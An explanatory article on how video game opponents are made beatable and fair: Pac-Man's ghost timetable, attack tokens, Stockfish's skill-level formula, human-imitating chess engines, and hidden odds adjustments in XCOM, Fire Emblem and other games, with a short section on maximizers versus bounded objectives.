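# Game opponents designed to be beatable and fair, and what they show about AI with bounded objectives

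## What is a computer opponent for?

A video game that one person can play alone usually needs an opponent. Opponent AI is the program that controls the player's rivals or enemies, such as the other cars in a race, the guards in a shooter, or the rival empires in a strategy game. Developers call this program "the AI" whatever technique it uses. In commercial games, it has mostly followed rules that people wrote by hand, with no learning involved.

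The makers of a computer opponent seldom want it to win every time. Someone who enters a chess engine in a tournament wants it to win as often as possible, but a game whose guards always kill the player is broken. A lecturer at the University of Michigan summed up the job of enemies in a shooter as "die lots, win little", and the job of the AI in a racing game as keeping races close.

### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

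In *Playing to Lose*, a talk at the 2008 Game Developers Conference, Soren Johnson, the designer and programmer of *Civilization IV*, distinguished "good" AI, which plays to win, from "fun" AI, which plays so that the player can win. Announcing the talk, Johnson (2008) described the choice as one between treating the AI as the player's opponent and treating it as an extension of the game's design, and asked, "Do we even want the AI to win?" In *Good AI, but always Fun AI*, a programmer who blogs as Kartones concluded from Johnson's slides that a fun AI should lose to a player who is skilled or who has chosen a low difficulty level.

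*Civilization* is a series of turn-based strategy games in which the player builds an empire across history alongside rival empires run by the computer. Johnson places it between the two extremes, and explained why in *AI and Designers Discussion*, an e-mail exchange with other developers. People play strategy games for a very long time, and once they have mastered the rules, it is mostly the opponents that keep them interested, so the opponents need to play competently. But a human playing to win will betray an ally as soon as it is useful, and Johnson did not want the computer to treat the player that way. One viewer of the talk recalled its example of taking a technology in exchange for peace, then invading on the next turn.

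Alex Hutchinson, another developer in the exchange and a creative director at EA Montreal, was arguing with engineers who wanted enemy soldiers to stay in cover and sprint to new cover when the player outflanked them. Hutchinson wanted the outflanked soldier to look shocked and then get shot. Tara Teich, an AI programmer who had spent about five years on real-time strategy games, took the opposite approach of building the strongest opponent possible, on the assumption that it would still be worse than a human, then handicapping it on the easy levels and giving it advantages on the hard ones. Josh Mosqueira of Ubisoft Montreal said the team on *Company of Heroes*, a war game, tried to make the AI more efficient and ruthless as a match went on, but this made it obvious that the opponent was a machine, because even expert humans did not play like that.

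Players disagree too. In *Soren Johnson's Blog*, a thread on a *Civilization* fan forum, one player complained that the "fun" rulers in *Civilization IV* who don't try to win end up handing their land to a ruler who does, so the luck of who starts next to whom can decide a game at the outset. Others replied that uneven rulers had character and that the luck was what kept them playing. A single thread can't show how common either view is. But the complaint does identify a real drawback of an opponent that goes easy on everyone, which is that it changes the contest for all sides in a game with many.

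### Why Pac-Man's ghosts retreat

Opponents that hold back are almost as old as commercial video games. In *Pac-Man*, which Namco released in 1980, the player steers a yellow disc through a maze, eating dots, while four ghosts chase it. Every so often the ghosts stop chasing and head for the four corners of the maze.

Toru Iwatani, who designed Pac-Man, has explained this several times and fairly consistently. In an interview from a 1986 book, which MAMEWorld (1986) reproduces, he said that it would be "too stressful" for Pac-Man to be hunted without pause, and that a human being under constant attack becomes discouraged. So the ghosts attack, disperse, regroup and attack again, and the lulls shrink over time. In a longer interview, *ゲーム AI の原点『パックマン』はいかにして生み出されたのか* (roughly, "How did Pac-Man, the origin of game AI, come about?"; Iwatani, Miyake and Takahashi, 2019), he said he wanted the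 player, when nearly surrounded, to see the ghosts turn away and feel lucky.

The game's code supports his account. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) gives the ghosts' timetable, based on a disassembly of the original program. On the first level the ghosts scatter for 7 seconds and chase for 20, twice, then scatter for 5 and chase for 20, then scatter for 5 more and chase from then on. They spend 24 of the first 84 seconds not chasing the player. From the second level on, the third chase lasts more than 17 minutes and the last scatter a sixtieth of a second, so in practice the player gets only three breaks.

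The game is lenient in other ways too. Only two ghosts are in the maze at the start; the third comes out after the player has eaten 30 dots, and the fourth later still. After the player loses a life, only one ghost begins the chase, because Iwatani reasoned that someone who had just failed against four should not have to face four again at once. On the first level, the ghosts move at 75 percent of Pac-Man's maximum speed. Pac-Man moves at 80 percent, but slows to about 71 percent while eating dots, so ghosts gain on him when he eats and fall behind when he runs through empty corridors. Ghosts don't become faster than Pac-Man in empty corridors until level 21.

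Iwatani also had to make the ghosts more dangerous. In an early version, all four were red and followed Pac-Man in a line, which left the way ahead safe and the game dull. He asked the programmer, Shigeo Funaki, for ghosts that would gather around the player, and Funaki gave each one its own way of moving. Miyake, in *Researching AI Technologies Created in Japan in the 1980s and 1990s*, calls *Pac-Man* the first game with a "meta AI", a program that directs the rhythm of the whole game rather than a single character.

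Namco also had commercial reasons to be kind to players. Iwatani's first game, *Gee Bee*, was too hard, and its sales fell quickly; in Bandai Namco's *Untold Stories of the Creation of PAC-MAN* (2021) he recalls wanting the next one not to upset the player. But an arcade game that was too easy also lost money, because each player occupied the machine for too long on one coin. The ghosts therefore had to entertain the player and then end the game after a reasonable time. Iwatani and colleagues recount that Namco once switched one of two *Pac-Man* machines in the same arcade to the harder overseas setting, and it then took in 2,000 yen a day more than the other. Iwatani said players did not notice the change and assumed they were having an off day.

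### Beatable and fair

An opponent is beatable if the player can win. It is fair, in the sense that matters most to a studio, if the player believes both sides obey the same rules. A game can easily achieve one of these aims and miss the other, though people often confuse them.

A computer opponent can be fair without being beatable. A tic-tac-toe program that searches every possible continuation follows the same rules as its human opponent and hides nothing. But it never loses, so most people would soon get bored of playing against it.

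*Puzzle Quest* shows the reverse. The player duels a computer-run enemy on a shared board, taking turns to line up three pieces of one colour. When a line disappears, new pieces drop in from out of sight, and sometimes three of a kind land together and score as a free match. In Game Developer's *GD Column 7* (2009), Johnson put the odds of this at around 2 percent, which is what seven equally likely kinds of piece would give (one in seven, twice over). Over fifty such drops on its own turns, the enemy has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one free match. Players can win these duels, and the developers insisted repeatedly that the drops were even, but many players remained convinced that the computer cheated.

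Johnson's proposed remedy was to actually cheat in the player's favour. He suggested giving lucky drops only to the human and restoring the balance by strengthening the enemy's equipment and spells, which the player can read about on the screen. The two sides would be less equal than before, but the game would feel fairer. Tampere University's *What is fairness, really?* gives a similar example from chess, in which a stronger player starts with some pieces removed. The game is measurably lopsided but can still feel fairer than an even one.

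A computer opponent cheats when the game gives it information, resources or luck that the stated or implied rules don't allow. A difficulty level is different because the player has asked for the extra challenge. Johnson concedes that the line blurs in practice. A "hard" setting may consist entirely of advantages that would count as cheating if the player hadn't chosen them.

### Why symmetrical games make fairness harder

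In a symmetrical game, the computer and the player face the same task under the same nominal rules. Johnson (2010), in *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola*, lists *StarCraft*, *Street Fighter*, *Puzzle Quest* and *Halo* as examples. He contrasts them with asymmetrical games such as *Super Mario Bros.* and *Half-Life*, where the enemies are obstacles that a designer can tune freely. Players don't expect the enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* to follow Mario's rules. Johnson told GamesRadar, in *CIVilized conversation with Soren Johnson*, that players of asymmetrical games want enemies to behave believably, for example by running away when scared and not getting stuck on things. A designer can still break players' trust in these games, for instance with guards who instantly spot a player hiding in shadow, but has little reason to.

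In a symmetrical game, a player who has built a city or raised an army under the rules knows roughly what each requires and can see when a rival has needed less. The designer has a strong reason to give the computer this advantage, because it often cannot keep up otherwise. In 2010, Johnson listed trust and betrayal, long-term investment and wars on several fronts among the things that game AI handled badly. Programs that learn have since shortened that list, but most of these games date from a time when AI had those limitations.

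Leaving the weakness alone also has a drawback. Johnson cites the journalist Tom Chick, who enjoyed *Empire: Total War* more as he learned it, then less once he saw that the AI could not play it. The AI could not carry out a proper invasion by sea. A player who discovers this can stop guarding the coast, and from then on is exploiting a known defect in the program.

Players may find a computer opponent unfair even when it treats humans and machines equally. In the original *Civilization*, the computer's empires declared war on a human who was leading in 1900 AD. Players felt ganged up on, although, as Johnson remarks in the Game Developer column, most of them would have done the same to a leading friend. For *Civilization III*, the developers made the AI ignore whether a rival was human or machine in diplomacy. They also made it sell technology to poor neighbours for whatever gold they had,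 as good human players do. The computer's empires traded freely and stayed level with one another, and to players, who could see the results but not the even-handed rule behind them, they looked like a cartel. In *Civilization IV*, the studio deliberately restricted trade between the computer's empires.

### Four ways to limit an opponent

Developers who want a weaker or more agreeable opponent can intervene in four places, and one game may use several.

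- Restrict what it can see or do. The program in a mahjong game has every tile in memory, but Yoichi Miyaji's *Gambler Jiko Chushinha* (1987), as Miyake reports, chose its moves using only what a human player could also see. Sid Meier, who created *Civilization*, put nuclear weapons in the first game and did not let the computer use them.
- Make it choose worse. When Pac-Man eats one of the four large dots, the ghosts turn blue and pick their turns with a pseudo-random number generator, so they wander where they had been hunting. Hutchinson's soldier, who stands in shock when he ought to run, belongs here too.
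- Have it aim at a close result. Racing games often do this by rubber-banding, which speeds up rivals that are behind the player and slows those ahead. The case for it in the University of Michigan lectures is that a race needs competition, and designers can't count on every player becoming good enough to provide it.
- Change its resources and odds. *Civilization* gives the computer discounts on the higher difficulty levels and penalties on the lowest, and the lucky drops that Johnson proposed for *Puzzle Quest* would shift the odds.

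A studio can fix any of these in advance or vary them while the game runs. Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) means changing a game's difficulty during play according to how the player is doing. Namco's *Xevious* (1982) chose its flying enemies from a table ordered from weak to strong, and moved back to weaker ones when the player died. Most of *Pac-Man*'s timetable is fixed instead, so the ghosts retreat after the same number of seconds however the player is doing.

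### Maximizers and bounded objectives

The third item in that list changes the opponent's goal. The others can leave the goal unchanged and make the opponent worse at pursuing it. The difference matters for anyone who wants to specify an AI that does less than it could.

A maximizer is an agent that picks whatever action scores highest on its objective, no matter how high its score already is. For example, a racing opponent built to finish in the shortest possible time will nudge the player's car into the gravel if that saves a tenth of a second and nothing in the objective counts against it. Giving the opponent a weaker engine would make it lose more races, but wouldn't stop it from nudging the player's car.

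A bounded objective is a goal that an agent can fully meet, or one that limits the effort or means the agent uses to pursue it. "Finish within two seconds of the player, and never touch another car" is bounded in both ways. A gap of 1.9 seconds meets the goal as fully as a gap of 0.1, so a car on course for either has no reason to try anything drastic.

A goal can sound modest and still be unbounded. "Finish as close to the player as possible" seems friendlier than "win", but a program with that goal is still a maximizer. It can always make a small gap smaller, by braking on the final straight or by shoving a slow player towards the line. The clause about means is also needed, since a car could secure its two-second gap by blocking the player for the whole race. More formal proposals for limited agents include the satisficer, which accepts any option scoring above a set threshold, and the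 quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of ordinary actions.

In *Pac-Man*, the limit is instead a timer that the red ghost cannot influence. During a chase, the ghost heads straight for the player, and nothing in its pursuit rule moderates it. The chase ends when the timer runs out.

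## How is an opponent made to play worse?

Unlike a human player, a computer opponent has the exact position of everything in the game in memory and can act on it at once. Mick West, who later co-founded the studio Neversoft, had to deal with this advantage in his first commercial game, *Steve Davis World Snooker*. In *Intelligent Mistakes* (2009), West recalls that his unrestricted opponent could pot any ball off two cushions, and that it made the perfect break of 147 every time unless the cue ball also fell into a pocket. He had to make its aim less accurate, even on the hardest setting, and let it use cushions only when another ball blocked the direct shot.

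### Sight, reaction time and aim

A guard in a stealth game always knows where the player is unless a programmer writes code to prevent it. That code usually checks whether the player is within range and inside the guard's field of view, and whether a wall stands between them. In *AI Follies*, Young also lists light, camouflage and the guard's general alertness, which goes up if the guard has found a body. In *Halo* (2001), a shooter by Bungie, each enemy has its own limited knowledge. Butcher and Griesemer's talk on the game's AI, *The Illusion of Intelligence*, describes enemies that see and hear for themselves, remember only nearby or crucial objects, and can be wrong about where the player is.

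The program's reaction speed also needs a limit. At 60 frames a second, the program can respond within 17 milliseconds, while a person takes around a quarter of a second to respond to something they see. "Artificial Stupidity", a 2004 book chapter by the game programmer Lars Lidén, lists useful handicaps. Laird and Jamin taught it to students at Michigan in *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*. One of Lidén's rules is that an enemy should never shoot when it first sees the player. It should run for cover or look for a good firing position, which gives the player time to react.

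Delaying an enemy's reactions can backfire. Early versions of *Halo* had a short pause between an enemy seeing the player and recognising a threat. Playtesters assumed it was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. Bungie restored the pause for the Jackal snipers in *Halo 3*, and Wu (2007), in *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, a post on a fan site, thought it made what had been one of the most frustrating parts of *Halo 2* far more enjoyable. Perhaps the delay is harder to notice in snipers because they are usually far away.

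A programmer can easily weaken an opponent's aim by adding an error to the angle of each shot. Laird and Jamin report that *Half-Life* gave its enemies' weapons a spread of as much as 40 degrees. If the shots are spread evenly from left to right across that angle, and the player is half a metre wide, the player fills about 3 degrees of it at ten metres. About 7 percent of the shots are then horizontally on target, compared with about 36 percent at two metres. The player hears constant gunfire and keeps moving, but is in serious danger only at close range.

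Poor aim lowers the average damage, but several shots can still land at once. Say five enemies each fire once a second and hit one time in five. The player takes one hit a second on average, but three or more shots will land in the same second about 6 percent of the time, or three to four times a minute. In *Using Your Combat AI Accuracy to Balance Difficulty*, Ocio Barriales gives these unexpected spikes as one reason fights against several shooters are hard to balance.

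### Taking turns to attack

Another of Lidén's rules deals with the spikes directly. Enemies should attack "kung-fu style", with only a couple coming at the player at a time, even when more could. The rest should look busy by reloading or changing position.

Many action games do this with attack tokens. A token is permission to attack, and the game keeps a fixed number of them in a pool. With five enemies (A to E) and two tokens, a fight goes like this:

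1. A and B ask for tokens first and get them. Both start to attack.
2. C, D and E ask and get nothing. They circle, shout or reload, and ask again a moment later.
3. A finishes its attack and gives its token back. C takes it and attacks.
4. The player kills B in the middle of a swing. The game has to return B's token to the pool, where D can take it. If the token disappeared with B, only one enemy could attack at a time from then on, and after a second such death the survivors would circle forever.

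Suppose each attacking enemy deals 5 points of damage a second and the player kills one enemy every four seconds. Without tokens, the player takes 25 points a second at first and 300 over the whole fight. With two tokens, the player never takes more than 10 points a second and takes 180 in total. The tokens cut the peak damage rate by 60 percent, but total damage by only 40 percent. With tokens, the first three kills don't reduce the damage rate, because at least two enemies are still alive to attack.

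The number of tokens can also set the difficulty. In a fan forum post, *The attack token system in Doom Eternal breaks occasionally for no reason*, the player DoomGuy2077 writes that the game's lower difficulties have fewer tokens. The player complains that the system occasionally seems to fail and every monster attacks at once.

In some games, an enemy needs more tokens for some attacks than for others. Packt's *Building a fighting circle*, a programming tutorial, takes its method from *Kingdoms of Amalur: Reckoning*, where a manager assigns a weight to each enemy around the player and to each attack. If there are two tokens and a giant's charge needs both, the giant can only attack alone. It may never attack if smaller enemies keep taking each token as it comes free, so the programmer needs some way to reserve tokens for it.

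Enemies that wait their turn to attack can look staged. Tuts+'s *Battle Circle AI* contrasts *Assassin's Creed* and *Batman: Arkham Asylum*, where enemies take turns and give plenty of warning, with *Dark Souls*, where they readily mob the player. Crowds in the first two games are meant to make the player feel powerful, while those in *Dark Souls* are meant to be avoided.

### Mistakes that look human

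Token systems and poor aim limit what an opponent can do. A designer can also have it make a specific mistake, and West's snooker game shows why random error is a poor way to produce one.

For the easy mode, West added a random error to the angle of each shot. The clients complained that the AI was too good, so West made the expert mode less accurate. They complained about that too, and said the AI was still too good. When they visited the office, West learned that they meant the easy mode. They liked how often it missed but thought its positional play was too strong, because it kept leaving the cue ball in a good place for its next shot or a bad place for the player's.

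The game had no positional play, because the program worked out how to hit one ball into a pocket and ignored where the cue ball went afterwards. According to West, people assume a computer reasons as they would, so when the cue ball stopped somewhere useful, they thought the program had intended it. The program could pot a ball from almost anywhere, so almost every position looked useful.

West concluded that the program should calculate more to play worse. A snooker opponent should miss on purpose and leave the cue ball where the player has a good shot. An alien in a shooter should sometimes break cover, apparently by accident, just as the player comes close. A person could plausibly make such mistakes, and they give the player an opening. A random miss may look implausible, and it can leave the player with no shot, which feels like bad luck or even cheating.

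West tried this in *World Series of Poker*, where the weak and strong opponents both ran tens of thousands of simulated hands to estimate their chances. The strong opponent then made the best move, while the weak one sometimes chose a worse move that didn't look stupid. It might fold a decent hand against a big raise, as a nervous beginner would, or call when the odds were slightly too poor. The method suits poker because luck hides mistakes, and a player rarely sees enough to tell whether a particular fold was wrong.

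Lidén's chapter has similar advice for action games. Players like to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so the designer should choose the weaknesses before players find unplanned ones. An enemy might stop moving before it attacks, or react slowly when the player comes up behind it. It might occasionally run into a trip mine that it could have avoided. Lidén also suggests having enemies attack hard until the player is nearly dead and then ease off, so that the player feels they have barely survived.

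An opening only helps if the player notices it. In *Halo*, the small enemies called Grunts run away when their leader dies, but at first nobody in the playtests noticed. Bungie then made every Grunt run every time, waving its arms and screaming, sometimes with a line of dialogue to explain why. The designers still guessed that fewer than a third of players realized the leader's death made the Grunts run.

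The chess program Fritz went furthest in giving the human chances to get ahead. According to West, people dislike starting with extra pieces against a computer, even though weaker players often accept them from stronger human opponents. Fritz's programmers therefore hid the handicap in the program's play. Fritz steered towards positions where the human could win material or get a better position by playing well, and once the human had done so, it played to win. In these handicap modes, the program had a goal besides winning, and meeting it took more calculation than playing at full strength.

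### Weakened chess engines

The simplest way to weaken a chess engine is to let it calculate less. An engine searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to, so a shorter search gives worse scores. West objects that the engine then makes mistakes so stupid that no human would make them. An engine that looks four moves ahead will detect every trap that closes within four moves but fall into one that closes on the fifth.

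Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, also weakens the final choice. It has a skill level from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength. In the source code of Stockfish 17 (2024), a lower level works as follows:

1. The engine finds and scores at least four candidate moves, when it would normally need only the best. In its internal units, a pawn is worth 208 points.
2. It makes its choice when the search reaches a depth of one more than the skill level. At level 0, the scores therefore come from a search to depth 1.
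3. It calculates a weakness, which is 120 minus twice the level.
4. It adds a bonus to each candidate's score and plays the move with the highest total.

The bonus is

(weakness × gap + spread × r) ÷ 128

where *gap* is how far the move scores below the best one, *spread* is the difference between the best and worst candidates (but never more than 208), and *r* is a random whole number from 0 up to one less than the weakness, drawn afresh for each move.

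The first part of the bonus gives a bad move back most of what it lost. At level 0 it returns 120/128 of the gap, so a move that is a whole pawn worse ends up only 13 points behind. The second part is luck. Here is one possible draw at level 0:

| Move | Score | Gap | r | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 30 | 48 | 148 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 180 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 10 | 91 | 111 |
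| D | −108 | 208 | 100 | 357 | 249 |

The engine plays D, the worst of the four moves. Over many draws with these scores, it would play A about 28 percent of the time and D about 20 percent. At level 19 the figures would be about 45 percent and 2 percent.

Players often complain that weakened engines alternate strong moves with absurd blunders, and the formula shows how this can happen. In a quiet position, the four best moves may be almost equally good, so the engine plays well whichever it picks, even though a human beginner could easily go wrong. Suppose instead that the player captures a bishop and only one move recaptures. The other three candidates are each about 800 points worse. Nearly any human would recapture without thinking, but at level 0 the engine fails to do so about half the time. At level 10 it always recaptures, because randomness can overcome a gap of at most 735 points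 at that level, or about three and a half pawns. At level 0 the limit is about fifteen pawns, which is more than a queen is worth.

So the engine's mistakes are most obvious in positions where people find the right move easily. Adjusting the amount of randomness changes how often the engine makes such mistakes, but the formula doesn't account for which moves people find hard.

### Engines that imitate people

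An opponent can learn to make human mistakes by training on human games. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia, a neural network that takes a chess position and predicts the move a person would play. They trained nine versions on games from the free chess site Lichess, each for players near one rating between 1100, which is fairly weak on that site, and 1900. Unlike opponents that learn to win by trial and error, Maia gets no reward for winning, and it plays without searching ahead.

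The usual test is move-matching, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the human made. Maia matched slightly more than half the moves of players near its target rating, while Stockfish matched about four in ten at best. A score near 100 percent is unlikely because two players with the same rating often choose different moves, and one player may choose different moves on different days.

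A model can predict human moves well and still play at the wrong strength. If Maia always plays the most likely move, it leaves out the blunders particular to each player, because few others would make them. The version trained on 1100-rated players is therefore stronger than the people it imitates. Versions trained on strong players have the opposite problem and play too weakly, because those players calculate many moves ahead, which is hard for a network to copy without searching.

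Later systems have addressed both problems. Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as an input, so its play changes smoothly from one level to the next. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Yiming Zhang et al., 2024) introduced Allie, which matched about 56 percent of human moves. Allie also imitates how long people think and when they resign, and it searches further in positions where a human would think longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from its opponent's by 49 rating points on average, which is close to an even match. Maia4All (2025) imitates particular people and needs about 20 of a person's games, where earlier methods needed thousands.

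Anyone can play Maia free on Lichess, and subscription services such as Noctie and Chessiverse sell practice against human-like opponents. The method depends on a large supply of recorded human games, which exists for chess but not for a new game. It copies people's skill along with their errors, so an opponent that plays exactly like a 1500-rated human will still beat a 1200-rated one most of the time. It also doesn't create opportunities for the player, which Fritz did.

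### Do tougher enemies seem smarter?

Making an enemy easier to beat can also make it seem less intelligent. Bungie found this while testing *Halo*. For its playtests the studio brought in 25 to 35 people who weren't keen players and had never tried the game, let them play for an hour, and then gave them a survey. Butcher and Griesemer compare the results of a test with weak enemies and one with tough enemies:

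| Answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

When the enemies were made tougher, the share of players who called them very intelligent rose from 8 to 43 percent. Butcher and Griesemer summarise the lesson as "Tougher = Smarter" and list it alongside the enemies' lifespan. An enemy that dies in the first second has no time to take cover or retreat, even if it is programmed to.

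These were small tests. The percentages would fit 25 players in the first and 28 in the second. If so, the number who rated the enemies "very intelligent" rose from 2 to 12. That is a large change for such small groups, but the slides don't show whether toughness was the only difference between the two versions. Oddly, fewer people found the tough enemies too hard. The weak enemies were probably well below what even inexperienced players wanted, so Bungie could strengthen them a good deal without making the game too hard for those players.

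If lifespan is the reason, then how a studio weakens an enemy matters as much as how much it weakens it. Cutting the enemy's health makes the game easier but gives the player less time to see it do anything clever. Giving it worse aim or fewer attack tokens also makes the game easier, but lets it live longer.

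## Why do games hide help for the player?

A studio can let the player win by weakening the opponent. It can also leave the opponent alone and change the rules in the player's favour, often without saying so. Help that is not disclosed is a hidden advantage, which is a benefit to either side that the game does not tell the player about.

In his keynote at the 2010 Game Developers Conference, Sid Meier explained why designers are tempted to give players hidden help. As VentureBeat (2010) quotes him, players who receive 100 gold pieces for winning a war never question the reward, but after a setback they complain that the game is broken or that the AI is cheating. Random events make them especially suspicious. According to Game Developer, Meier said the player feels that "the computer rolled that random number just to be difficult". Players therefore rarely complain about luck that favours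 them, but unbiased luck can lead them to accuse the game of cheating, as happened with *Puzzle Quest*.

### Losing at three to one

Meier's main example was *Civilization Revolution*, a version of the series for consoles. Before a fight, the game showed the strength of both units, such as 1.5 against 0.5. At those odds of 3 to 1, the stronger unit won 75 percent of the time. Teti (2010), in *AVC at GDC '10, Day Four*, and Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology* (2010) describe how the testers reacted:

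- They hated losing at 3 to 1 and expected to win every time. When they won a fight at 1 to 3, they put it down to their own brilliant tactics.
- They could accept an occasional loss at 2 to 1, but two such losses in a row enraged them.
- They thought a loss at 20 to 10 was outrageous, although the ratio is the same as 2 to 1.

Meier's studio, Firaxis, changed the game to suit each reaction. It first added more dice rolls to every battle, which helps the stronger side because luck averages out. For example, a favourite with a 75 percent chance in each round would win a best-of-seven battle about 93 percent of the time. Firaxis also made the result of a battle depend on earlier ones, so that a player who had just lost at 2 to 1 was less likely to lose again. If the battles were independent, a player would lose two in a row at those odds one time in nine. Teti remarks that the developers had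 coded in the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck evens out over time. Finally, Firaxis made victory more likely at 20 to 10 than at 2 to 1.

Teti writes that the game remained as challenging as before. If so, Firaxis must have made other parts of the game harder to offset some of the help it gave the player in these fights.

For *Civilization IV*, Soren Johnson and his colleagues had tried the opposite remedy, adding a help mode that showed the exact probability of winning each fight. In Game Developer's *GD Column 9* (2009), Johnson argues that the game should estimate odds for players because people do it so badly, treating 99 percent as no different from 100. He reports that the display "drastically increased player satisfaction". He also suggests a "deck of dice", which deals out every possible roll once before any repeats, to limit bad streaks under a rule that the player could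 know about. Neither designer gives figures, so their accounts don't show which remedy works better.

### When 85 percent means 95

Firaxis also makes *XCOM*, a series in which the player's soldiers take turns shooting at aliens. Before the player commits to a shot, the game displays the chance that it will hit. In the interview *Jake Solomon explains the careful use of randomness in XCOM 2*, the lead designer says that players see 85 percent and think it "basically should not miss". On the lower difficulty settings, the game therefore raises the actual chance to match that expectation, and a displayed 85 percent is often closer to 95.

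Anand Gupta, a designer on the earlier *XCOM: Enemy Within*, told PCGamesN about another adjustment. On the Easy and Normal settings only, a "bad streak breaker" improves the player's odds after misses, and it grows stronger as the player loses soldiers. Gupta said that on Easy, a player who has missed three times in a row will not miss the fourth shot, even if the displayed chance to hit is 1 percent.

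A player called Mirado, in *XCOM 2 Is (Un)Fair*, looked up the sequel's numbers in its files. On Rookie, the easiest setting, the game multiplies the displayed chance by 1.2, and on Veteran by 1.1. For shots above 50 percent, it then adds 10 points for each miss since the last hit. Commander has no multiplier but adds 15 points per miss. Assisted shots can't go above 95 percent. Legend, the hardest setting, has no assistance at all. For a soldier whose shots all show 70 percent, these rules give the following true chances:

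| Setting | First shot | After one miss | After two misses | Odds of missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rookie | 84% | 94% | 95% | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Veteran | 77% | 87% | 95% | about 1 in 670 |
| Commander | 70% | 85% | 95% | about 1 in 440 |
| Legend | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1 in 37 |

The same rules raise Solomon's 85 percent to 95 percent on Rookie and 93.5 percent on Veteran, which fits his account. UFOpaedia's *Difficulty (XCOM2)*, a page on a community wiki, likewise lists aim assistance that shrinks as the difficulty rises and disappears on Legend. On Rookie, if the squad has fewer than five soldiers, each alien hit also lowers the aliens' aim by 10 points for the rest of the turn.

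Players still believed that *XCOM* cheated against them. PC Gamer's *Just like XCOM, superhero comedy Dispatch cheats random percentages of success* describes this as a constant complaint. Even with a true 95 percent chance to hit, someone who takes 200 shots should expect to miss ten, and people remember the misses.

*Dispatch*, a comedy in which the player sends superheroes to emergencies, copied the idea and took it further. Its directors, Herman and Lenart, explained the rules in their 2026 Game Developers Conference talk, *Turning a "Dead" Genre into a Breakout Hit*. According to PC Gamer, any job with a displayed chance above 76 percent succeeds automatically. After the player has benefited three times, the game uses the true odds until a job above 76 percent fails, and then the automatic successes resume. If every automatic success counts towards the three, jobs shown at 80 percent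 succeed seven times in eight in the long run and never fail twice in a row. The game also raises any chance from 1 to 14 percent to 15. Testers called the result fair, if a bit easy. The developers turned off all the help in the last episode, when the city is on fire.

### Fire Emblem's two rolls

The tactical game series *Fire Emblem* also displays a chance to hit. In many of the games, one unlucky hit can lose the player a character for good. *Victory Probability in the Fire Emblem Arena* (Brockmann, 2018) describes how the series decides whether an attack hits. The first five games drew a random whole number from 0 to 99, and the attack hit if the number was below the displayed chance. From *The Binding Blade* on, most of the games have drawn two numbers and compared their average with the displayed chance.

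The average of two numbers is extreme only if both numbers are, so this method makes likely events more likely and unlikely events less likely. At a displayed 99 percent, the attack misses only if both numbers are 99, which happens once in 10,000 attacks, so the true chance of a hit is 99.99 percent.

In general, we can find the true chance by writing the displayed chance as a fraction *h* and treating the two draws as a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The attack hits if the two draws add up to less than 2*h*.

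- If *h* is at least one half, the misses fill a right-angled triangle in one corner of the square. Its two short sides are each 2(1 − *h*) long, so its area is 2(1 − *h*)². The true chance of a hit is about 1 − 2(1 − *h*)².
- If *h* is below one half, the hits fill a triangle in the opposite corner with short sides of 2*h*. The true chance is about 2*h*².

The game draws whole numbers, so the exact values in Fire Emblem Wiki's *True hit* differ slightly:

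| Displayed | Formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 98.10% |
| 70% | 82% | 82.30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.50% |
| 30% | 18% | 18.30% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.10% |

Unlike the bonuses in *XCOM*, this rule applies equally to both sides. It still favours the player, whose characters tend to attack at high odds and can be trained to dodge. Suppose three enemies each attack a nimble swordsman at a displayed 30 percent. His chance of escaping unhurt would be 34 percent if the display were accurate, but it is actually about 55 percent.

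Some later games, beginning with *Fire Emblem Fates*, keep part of this help. Displayed chances below 50 percent are accurate, so the swordsman again has a 34 percent chance, while higher ones still understate the true chance. Players have worked out the method by analysing the games, but they disagree on its details. Brockmann describes a weighted average of two numbers, while Fire Emblem Wiki describes a single number compared with a curved formula. At a displayed 90 percent, both give a true chance between 97 and 98 percent.

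### Staged danger

Action games seldom display odds, but they also hide help for the player. In September 2017 the designer Jennifer Scheurle asked other developers on Twitter which mechanics they hid from players to create a certain feeling. Game Developer (2017) reproduces some of the replies. Ken Levine, who created the shooter *BioShock*, wrote that an enemy's first shot at the player always missed, so that damage never came without warning. He added that this was the design and that he thought the team had fully implemented it. Paul Hellquist, the game's creative director, wrote that a player who was about to lose their last point of health instead became invulnerable for a second or two, which produced more narrow escapes.

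Several of these tricks compensate for the player's limited view. A person playing a shooter sees only what is in front of them, so they can't see an attack from behind in time to react. Kotaku (2017) reports that the Big Daddies, large armoured enemies in *BioShock*, slow down when the player faces away from them. *Game developers explain the little tricks players don't notice that improve gameplay* (Mosier, 2022) quotes a developer who says that enemies in *Dishonored 2* attack less often when the player's back is turned. Kotaku also quotes Tom Forsyth, who says that enemies in *Half-Life* who were waiting their turn to attack ran to random places and shouted lies such as "flanking".

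Scheurle's own example was that *Assassin's Creed* and *Doom* make the last bit of health worth more than it looks. If a player has 100 points of health and damage to the last 20 counts half, the player can absorb 120 points of damage, a third of it while the health bar shows a fifth or less. The player therefore spends much more of the fight apparently close to death. Scheurle later gave a different account of *Assassin's Creed*. In a 2018 talk, she cited the game director Ashraf Ismail as saying that the last block of health grows back faster than the others (Wawro, 2018, *Appreciating the magic (and power) of hidden game mechanics*).

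Some developers gave up on a trick because players could see it. Rick Lesley told Scheurle that he had tried restoring the health of enemy orcs during duels in *Shadow of Mordor*, because a skilled player could end the fight in seconds. Kotaku explains that players might have felt cheated, so the team instead made the duels grander with introductions and cinematic flourishes. Restoring the orcs' health also worked against players by undoing damage they had dealt.

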